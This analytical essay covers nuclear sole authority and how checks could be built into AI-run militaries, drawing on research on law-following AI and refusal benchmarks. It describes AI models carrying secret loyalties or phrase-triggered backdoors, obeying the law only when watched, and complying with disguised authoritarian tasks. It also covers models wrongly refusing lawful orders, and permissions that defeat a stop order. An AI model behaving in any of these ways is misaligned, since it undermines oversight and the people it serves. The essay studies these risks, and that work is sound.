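A false alarm in the United States four years earlier would have been even harder for a machine to recognize as false. Someone had loaded a training tape into a working warning computer, which then displayed what a real attack would look like. Only someone who could look beyond the sensor data could have found the mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack.

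### General Milley in January 2021

General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, became alarmed about President Donald Trump's behaviour after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, Milley told senior officers to consult him if they received a launch order (The Japan Times, 2021). He had each of them agree aloud, and reportedly regarded this as an oath. He also telephoned his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not planning an attack.

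Milley defended his actions in a memo to Congress. He wrote that he was part of the "chain of communication" for a nuclear order, because he would join the conference that authenticated it and make sure the president was fully informed. He accepted that he was not in the chain of command, so by his own account he could give advice but could not forbid an order. Knight-Boyle notes that officers would have had no duty to follow either his instructions or Schlesinger's, and that either man might have been unable to stop an order once he heard of it.

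Neither president gave a launch order, so nobody knows whether these improvised checks would have worked. If they had, an unelected official without clear legal authority would have blocked an elected president. Axios' *The danger of "sole authority" on nuclear weapons* (2021) explains that advisers resort to such measures because nobody has found a clear way to make a nuclear force act almost instantly without giving one person sole authority over it.

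The long record of non-use is therefore weak evidence of whether subordinates would stop a determined president. Presidents have also had their own strong reasons to hold back. CSIS's *A Sobering Duty*, a study of each president's experience with nuclear command, finds that most were horrified by what they learned. Those who considered attacking a nuclear power also had to expect retaliation.

### When the leader can't give the order

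An enemy might prevent retaliation by killing the only person who can order it. President Dwight Eisenhower dealt with this danger by delegating some of his authority in advance. In 1956 he allowed air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. By 1959 certain commanders could respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president in time.

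Eisenhower's successors worried that he had delegated too much authority over nuclear weapons. In January 1961 national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned John F. Kennedy that a commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Standing orders from 1957 to 1968 also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Lyndon Johnson revised the orders in 1968 so that commanders could answer a conventional attack only with conventional forces. The last known delegation, to the commander of North American air defence, ended in 1992.

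Delegation increased the number of commanders who could start a nuclear war, but none of them could stop another from doing so. Suppose five commanders each have a 1 percent chance of launching by mistake. If any of them can act alone, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 5 percent. If a launch requires two people to agree, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of wrongly agreeing, the chance is one in 10,000.

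The Soviet Union relied more on machinery. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was designed to allow retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The leaders would activate it during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and communication with the high command failed, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a version with no officers, but by most accounts the leadership rejected it.

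Perimeter may have made nuclear war less likely in one respect, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even after his death has less reason to fire at the first warning. But the officers in the bunker would have had to decide whether to launch based only on sensor readings and the loss of contact with their superiors.

In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch under the "chairman responsibility system", according to Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. The chairman, Xi Jinping, also leads the Communist Party. Singer doubts that any leader, least of all an authoritarian one, would hand this decision to a machine. He cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions. He thinks China's leaders want machines that carry out their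 orders and let them direct operations from Beijing.

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), it was unclear whether either country had taken any steps to put this into practice. Even if both governments keep the promise, it does not limit the power of a single person to make that decision.

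### Dahl and Scarry against the nuclear monarch

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had in effect handed nuclear decisions to "guardians", a small group that rules because it supposedly knows best, an idea that goes back to Plato. Dahl accepted that nuclear strategy requires technical knowledge that most citizens lack. But it also requires moral judgements, such as how many foreign civilians to threaten and what risks to accept, and he saw no reason to think that experts make these better than anyone else. Even the experts' technical knowledge is limited, because there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

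Dahl wanted ordinary citizens to have more influence over nuclear policy, and suggested that randomly chosen groups could study the issues. This would help to decide which weapons to build and when a president might use them, but it would not help a crew that had just received an order.

Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that the US Constitution put two checks on war. Congress has to declare it, and enough of the population has to be willing to fight it. She thinks the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, was partly meant to spread military power among the people. In her view, nuclear weapons remove both checks because a handful of people can kill millions without asking Congress or raising an army. She concludes that a country can't keep such weapons and remain a democracy.

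The second brake is the power to refuse, which Davidson and colleagues fear obedient machines would remove. Scarry probably overstates how well it worked. Presidents have fought several large conventional wars since 1945 without a declaration of war from Congress, and most soldiers obeyed. Her reading of the Second Amendment is also contentious, since the Supreme Court has based the right to bear arms mainly on individual self-defence. But a conventional war gives people time to object. American soldiers and voters turned against the Vietnam War over several years, whereas a nuclear war could be over before most people knew it had begun.

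### The reply from deterrence

Supporters of sole authority answer that deterrence depends on speed and on one clear source of orders. An enemy might be tempted to strike first if it expected American officials to argue while its missiles were in the air. If two people had to agree, one of them might be dead or out of reach. If each has a 90 percent chance of being available within ten minutes, the chance that both are is 81 percent, and they might still disagree. Knight-Boyle adds that the defence secretary, the usual candidate for the second vote, is unelected, so it is questionable whether the secretary should be able to overrule the president. The secretary also owes the job to the president and is therefore unlikely to try.

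This is a good argument about retaliation under attack, although even then the need for speed is debatable. Missiles on submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, so a president could wait for the warheads to land and still respond. The argument is much weaker when the president wants to strike first and no attack is on its way. An hour's delay would then do little harm, and it might give someone time to discover a mistake.

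Several proposals would restrict only first strikes. A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require Congress to approve any first strike. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the defence secretary certify that an order is genuine and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except when the country is under attack. Both plans would need to distinguish clearly between a first strike and a response to an imminent attack, and a president could try to exploit any ambiguity. They might also conflict with the president's constitutional powers as commander-in-chief. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher considers limits on first strikes a promising reform but thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. Knight-Boyle suspects that sole authority may be the best arrangement available while the weapons exist, and concludes that only eliminating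 them would remove the danger.

### Why an automated army would be different

Nuclear weapons can threaten states but are almost useless for governing people. A president who used one against a legislator or a strike would destroy the city around them. Singer points out that armed forces aim nuclear weapons at large targets, usually chosen in advance, while conventional war involves a constant search for small and moving ones. Controlling a population is more like that search. American presidents have had sole authority over nuclear weapons for eight decades without becoming dictators, but this is weak evidence that sole authority over an automated army would be safe, because to seize power at home they would still have needed soldiers and police, who could have refused.

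The things that discourage a president from using nuclear weapons would do much less to restrain a ruler with robots. Truman was horrified by the thought of killing 100,000 people, but a ruler could detain 40 lawmakers without killing anyone. Unarmed citizens also can't retaliate as another nuclear power could. And a ruler could begin with a few arrests and go further if nobody resisted, whereas no president could test the public's reaction to a nuclear war so gradually.

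In other ways, an automated army would give people more opportunity to intervene. A nuclear launch takes one order and a few minutes, but machines that policed a country would need instructions every day for years. Courts and legislatures would have time to object, and engineers to notice what the machines were doing. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together specialists in AI and nuclear weapons to compare the two, and one of them observed that slow human channels can help to calm a nuclear crisis. The group's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), warns that faster systems could take away the time people need to correct mistakes. With an automated army, the extra time would help only if someone other than the ruler could stop the machines.

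## Can checks be built into forces run by AI?

Nuclear command has strong protection against forged orders but very little against a bad order from the president. An automated army could easily have the same weakness. Torges draws on the experience of nuclear command to describe three kinds of safeguard for military AI and explains why governments are more likely to adopt some than others.

*Integrity of command* means that the machines act only on genuine orders. Engineers can require a cryptographic code that an impostor couldn't produce, and harden the systems that carry the orders. *Containment* limits the damage if someone gains control of part of the force. It restricts how many weapons any one commander or program can reach, and avoids flaws that the whole force shares. *Soundness of command* checks genuine orders from the top. Several people might have to approve an order, or officers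 and machines lower down might refuse it on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Commanders tend to welcome integrity and containment, which prevent other people from controlling their forces, and to resist soundness, which limits their own orders and usually needs their agreement. They would probably resist containment too if it applied to the person at the top. For example, a president might welcome a limit of 500 drones per colonel, but not a limit of 5,000 on the number a president can direct.

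Davidson and colleagues are a little more hopeful. Leaders don't know who will hold power after them, so even powerful ones have a reason to support limits that will also bind their rivals. Many potential usurpers may be opportunists who would act only if they already had the means. Safeguards that a determined ruler could eventually remove might still stop these opportunists.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

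In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make the most developed proposal for soundness of command. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes government work should be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law. Such an agent would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gave the order. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

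In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan use an example from a Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders SEAL Team Six, a Navy commando unit, to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, but the threat of prison would not deter AI agents. Lawsuits afterward would not solve the problem either, because legal immunities often protect the government and its agents. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore want AI agents to refuse illegal orders, rather than leaving the courts to deal with the consequences.

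Earlier legal scholars doubted machines could follow the law, because they assumed programmers would have to translate each statute into code. Current AI models can read statutes and reason about them in ordinary language. But legal duties currently apply only to people and organisations, so a machine can't, strictly speaking, break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties but need not have any rights.

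The proposal relies on the law rather than a company's own ethical principles because a democratic process produces the law and courts interpret it. This also makes the proposal easier for a government to accept. The Pentagon asks for models it can use for "all lawful purposes", so it has no obvious reason to object to a model that refuses unlawful uses, provided that the model applies the same interpretation of the law as the Pentagon.

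Some steps towards a seizure of power may be legal. Davidson and colleagues point out that inserting a secret loyalty into a model may not be against the law, so developers would need a separate rule against it. A ruler who already controls the legislature could also change the law first. Machines built to follow the law would then enforce the new law just as they enforced the old one, so they protect better against a sudden coup than against a leader who dismantles a democracy gradually through legislation.

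It is also hard to know whether a machine really is law-following. It might obey the law only while people are watching, or have a backdoor that lets someone with a secret phrase switch the restriction off. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge both problems and don't claim to have solved them.

### A limit on the force one person may direct

Davidson and colleagues also propose that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials, as they do in a human army, or large operations could require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with judges able to veto an operation.

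It is hard to say how much force one person or AI system can safely control. In Dahomey in 1967, about 60 soldiers already in the main city were enough for a coup. A limit set as a share of the whole army could therefore be too high to prevent one, and a much lower limit for machines near the capital or for tasks such as entering a parliament would make more sense. A limit on operations at home would also do little to slow commanders in a foreign war, when they need to move quickly.

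The officials who approve orders must be people the ruler can't replace. If each official has a 50 percent chance of approving an illegal order and the ruler needs three to agree, the order goes ahead 12.5 percent of the time. If the ruler needs only one to agree, and can replace those who refuse until three have been asked, it goes ahead 87.5 percent of the time. The first two officials Richard Nixon told to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor refused, but the third agreed. Judges with secure tenure, or legislators from more than one party, would be harder to bypass than generals or ministers.

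### Several suppliers

Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from several independent developers, mainly as a defence against secret loyalties. If three suppliers each run a third of a country's automated force, anyone who wants to direct a majority of it must control two suppliers' models. But if all three suppliers build on the same underlying model, one flaw or secret loyalty in that model is enough to capture the whole force.

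The table assumes that each underlying model has a 10 percent chance of being secretly compromised.

| Share of the force the plotter needs | Three unrelated models | One model behind all three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 27% | 10% |
| Two thirds | 2.8% | 10% |
| All of it | 0.1% | 10% |

Using three unrelated models makes it much less likely that a majority of the force is compromised. The chance of losing a majority to one plotter is below 2.8 percent, because two compromised models might be controlled by different plotters, such as a foreign spy and an ambitious executive, who would have no reason to cooperate.

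However, the chance that at least some of the force is compromised rises from 10 to 27 percent. If a third of the machines could seize the capital while the rest stood idle, buying from three suppliers would increase the danger. For the split to help, the other two thirds have to be ready to fight back, like the rival forces that rulers have used as counterbalances.

Independence between suppliers is also hard to achieve, because suppliers that all rely on one AI project share a single point of failure. A government would therefore have to check which models helped write the suppliers' software and train their systems, as well as which company signed the contract.

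None of this restrains a president who openly commands all three parts of the force. Dividing the force might not even make refusal more likely. If three models each independently have a 60 percent chance of obeying an illegal order, at least two will obey about 65 percent of the time, slightly more often than a single model would.

### Audits and rules for AI companies

Auditors need to do far more than talk to a model to check it for secret loyalties. In the experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the teams that found the hidden objective had access to the training data. Davidson and colleagues want outside auditors to see the data, the model's inner workings, and the training code and its change history. They also suggest that companies have different teams write a model's rules, prepare its training data and train it, so that one person can't tamper with every stage.

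A company can also compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights as soon as training ends and store copies in several places. Any later change to the weights would produce a different fingerprint. This would expose tampering after training, but not a loyalty inserted during training, because the original fingerprint would be computed from weights that already contained it.

Many companies also log how people use their models and look for misuse afterwards. That works when a plotter needs a long series of answers, but Davidson and colleagues note that one bad response from a military system could be catastrophic. They conclude that armed forces shouldn't deploy such systems until the systems are far more robust than they were in 2025. Auditors would also have to examine the force as a whole. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) use a small theoretical model to show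 that permissions that look safe individually can together defeat a lawful order to stop.

Cotra proposes two rules for AI companies. A company would have to offer for sale any model it uses internally, so it couldn't keep a decisive advantage to itself. It would also have to train its models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them differently. An outsider would have to check that the company followed both rules.

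She prefers these rules to keeping several companies at the same level. Parity would be difficult to engineer, and a close race would leave each company less time to make its models safe. But her first rule has a similar drawback, because a model that can design weapons or break into computer networks is dangerous in one company's hands and may be more dangerous if anyone can buy it. Where public release would be too risky, Davidson and colleagues propose sharing the model with many people inside the company, its auditors, and the executive and legislative branches of government.

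These checks would require governments to know what companies have built. Stix and colleagues recommend that each company document every advanced system before using it internally, share the document with selected government agencies, and set up a board to oversee internal use. They reviewed more than 20 legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them, "deploy" could be read to include use inside the company. Regulators might therefore be able to act without new laws, although companies could dispute that reading in court.

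### Do current models refuse?

Researchers have tested whether models turn down unlawful or authoritarian requests, and the results depend heavily on how obvious the wrongdoing is.

Models refuse most reliably when the request is plainly criminal. In an experiment described in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Mavi and colleagues gave eight leading models 322 prompts asking for help violating the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 percent of the prompts, and the best refused more than 98 percent. These violations were easy to recognise, though. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that refusals of explicit violations may tell us too little about how a model would behave in a real conflict, where much is ambiguous.

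*WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios and found no connection between how often a model refused to take part and how lawfully it acted when it did. Refusals also varied by region. No model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region, although the violence there was comparable to that in scenarios set elsewhere.

Hall, in *The Dictatorship Eval*, tested something closer to a seizure of power. In March 2026 he gave five models 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian methods, such as building a system to identify protest organisers. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, and Gemini resisted most. Grok complied with half of the direct requests and DeepSeek with nearly 80 percent. But all five almost always complied when asked to do a routine technical task within a larger project, even though the surrounding material showed that the project's purpose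 was authoritarian. Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human judgements.

That last result matters most for an automated army, because commanders break large orders into small ones. A drone may be instructed to fly to a set of coordinates and block a doorway without being told that the door belongs to a parliament. To refuse the operation, a person or system has to be able to see all of it.

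Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of ordinary requests for power, *PowerBench*. They wrote 576 requests in which a user wanted to gain power, reduce someone else's, or take it from someone else. They added 192 control requests that shifted no power but that a cautious model might still decline, such as requests for dark fiction. They sent all of them to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones.

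| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| User gains power and nobody loses it | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| User takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control requests | 20.3% |

Models were more cautious when the stakes were higher, refusing 13.8 percent of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3 percent of requests to take it from a whole society. They still helped with more than half of the society-level requests. These figures don't show that models would help with a coup, because none of the requests mentioned illegal or harmful methods, and a user who wants to beat a rival to a promotion has done nothing wrong. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which lowered refusals further in a preliminary check on eight models.

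The differences between models are probably more important than the averages, because a ruler who wanted help could use the most compliant model. Mean refusal rates in PowerBench ranged from about 1 percent to 35 percent. The models tested were ones that companies offer to the public, and Hall notes that the tests can't show what someone with special access could make a model do. Some military developers want to remove refusals altogether. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rejected up to 98.2 percent of questions in a test written by veterans, and calls for closed military models that never refuse.

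These developers have a fair complaint, since a medic or bomb-disposal officer may need an answer about explosives immediately. But a military model could be trained to answer soldiers' questions and still refuse an order to arrest a legislator.

### A machine that obeys and a machine that may refuse

A ruler whose military machines always obey no longer needs anyone's consent. But allowing the machines to refuse gives them, or whoever wrote their rules, power over the armed forces that no voter granted. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, made this objection to Anthropic's restrictions on its models. Hall quotes him as accusing the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

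The objection is stronger for machines than for soldiers. If one officer wrongly refuses a lawful order, another can usually carry it out, but if a model wrongly refuses, every copy may refuse at once, possibly in the middle of a war. An enemy could try to cause this by making a lawful order look unlawful, for example by feeding the machines false reports that a military target is full of civilians.

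Refusal also doesn't always protect a democracy. Suppose generals move against an elected president, and the president orders the automated force to defend the government. If the machines can't tell whose orders are lawful and decline to help either side, the generals may win. The machines would then have the same effect as the many soldiers who have stood aside during coups.

A model's refusals may serve an authoritarian government. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models identical political requests set in different countries. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. They were especially likely to refuse to help people organise, even for peaceful rallies in support of the government. *Blind Refusal* (2026) finds that models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are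 unjust or the authority behind them is illegitimate. A model that has learned to respect authority may therefore help a usurper who appears to hold office.

The best way to reduce these dangers is probably to keep the grounds for refusal very narrow. Suppose a machine refuses 99 percent of unlawful orders and mistakenly refuses one lawful order in 1,000. Suppose also that commanders give a million orders a year, and that the only unlawful ones are ten orders to use force inside the country.

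| Orders the machine checks | Number checked | Unlawful orders refused | Lawful orders refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 1,000,000 | About 10 | About 1,000 |
| Only orders to use force inside the country | 1,000 | About 10 | About 1 |

If the machine checks everything, about 99 of every 100 refusals are mistakes, and commanders will soon demand a way to override it. If it checks only the use of force at home, about 10 of every 11 refusals are correct. But it would then not stop war crimes abroad, so people would have to prevent those in some other way.

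It would also help if the machine paused and referred a doubtful order to a court or a committee of legislators instead of making the final decision itself. The legislature could write and publish the grounds for refusal, and neither the commander nor the supplier could change them alone. The machine would still have some power, but less than a general who can refuse for any reason and may have political ambitions. Referral would not work against a nuclear strike, when there might be only minutes to respond. It is much more practical for an order to occupy a parliament, because such an order can nearly always wait an hour.

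Hall thinks both sides of the argument are partly right. He wants models to get better at recognising what they are helping to build, and democratic institutions, regulation and contracts to determine what the models should do then. This is sensible, but it assumes those institutions will act before the machines are in service.

### Who sets the limits in practice

Most limits on military AI in the United States come from the Pentagon's own policies and its contracts with suppliers, and the government can change or get out of both.

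The main policy is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review for urgent military need. The directive is mainly meant to prevent accidents and unintended attacks. If a president sent drones to arrest legislators and a loyal officer supervised each one, the requirement for human judgment would not prevent the arrests.

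Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a supplier's contract could set firmer limits. The company signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared its model Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

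The government had used two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude was a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law.

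On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

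Whatever the court decides, the dispute weakens Davidson and colleagues' argument that contract terms would be hard for a leader to remove because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon got around Anthropic's terms by moving most of its classified work to other companies, and it made an example of Anthropic for refusing. Having several suppliers protects a country against a secret loyalty in one of them, but it also lets a government reject any supplier whose restrictions it dislikes. Contracts can't restrain a government for long unless all the suppliers insist on the same limits.

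Hegseth's objection still has some merit, because it would be strange for one company's executives to decide how a democracy may defend itself. A law binding the Pentagon and every supplier would avoid both problems. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that Congress should set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal decisions. It points out that autonomous weapons are most useful when communications fail and decisions are fast, which is also when AI is most fragile and no human can step in.

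O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if the government first proves, by a specified test, that the agents would refuse illegal orders. This would revive the approach of the old laws on standing armies, which made rulers ask repeatedly for money and permission. A president could object that such a law interferes with the executive's authority to interpret the law for itself. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good answers to this objection, but they want the constitutional argument to be airtight because the Supreme Court has been receptive to broad claims of presidential power.
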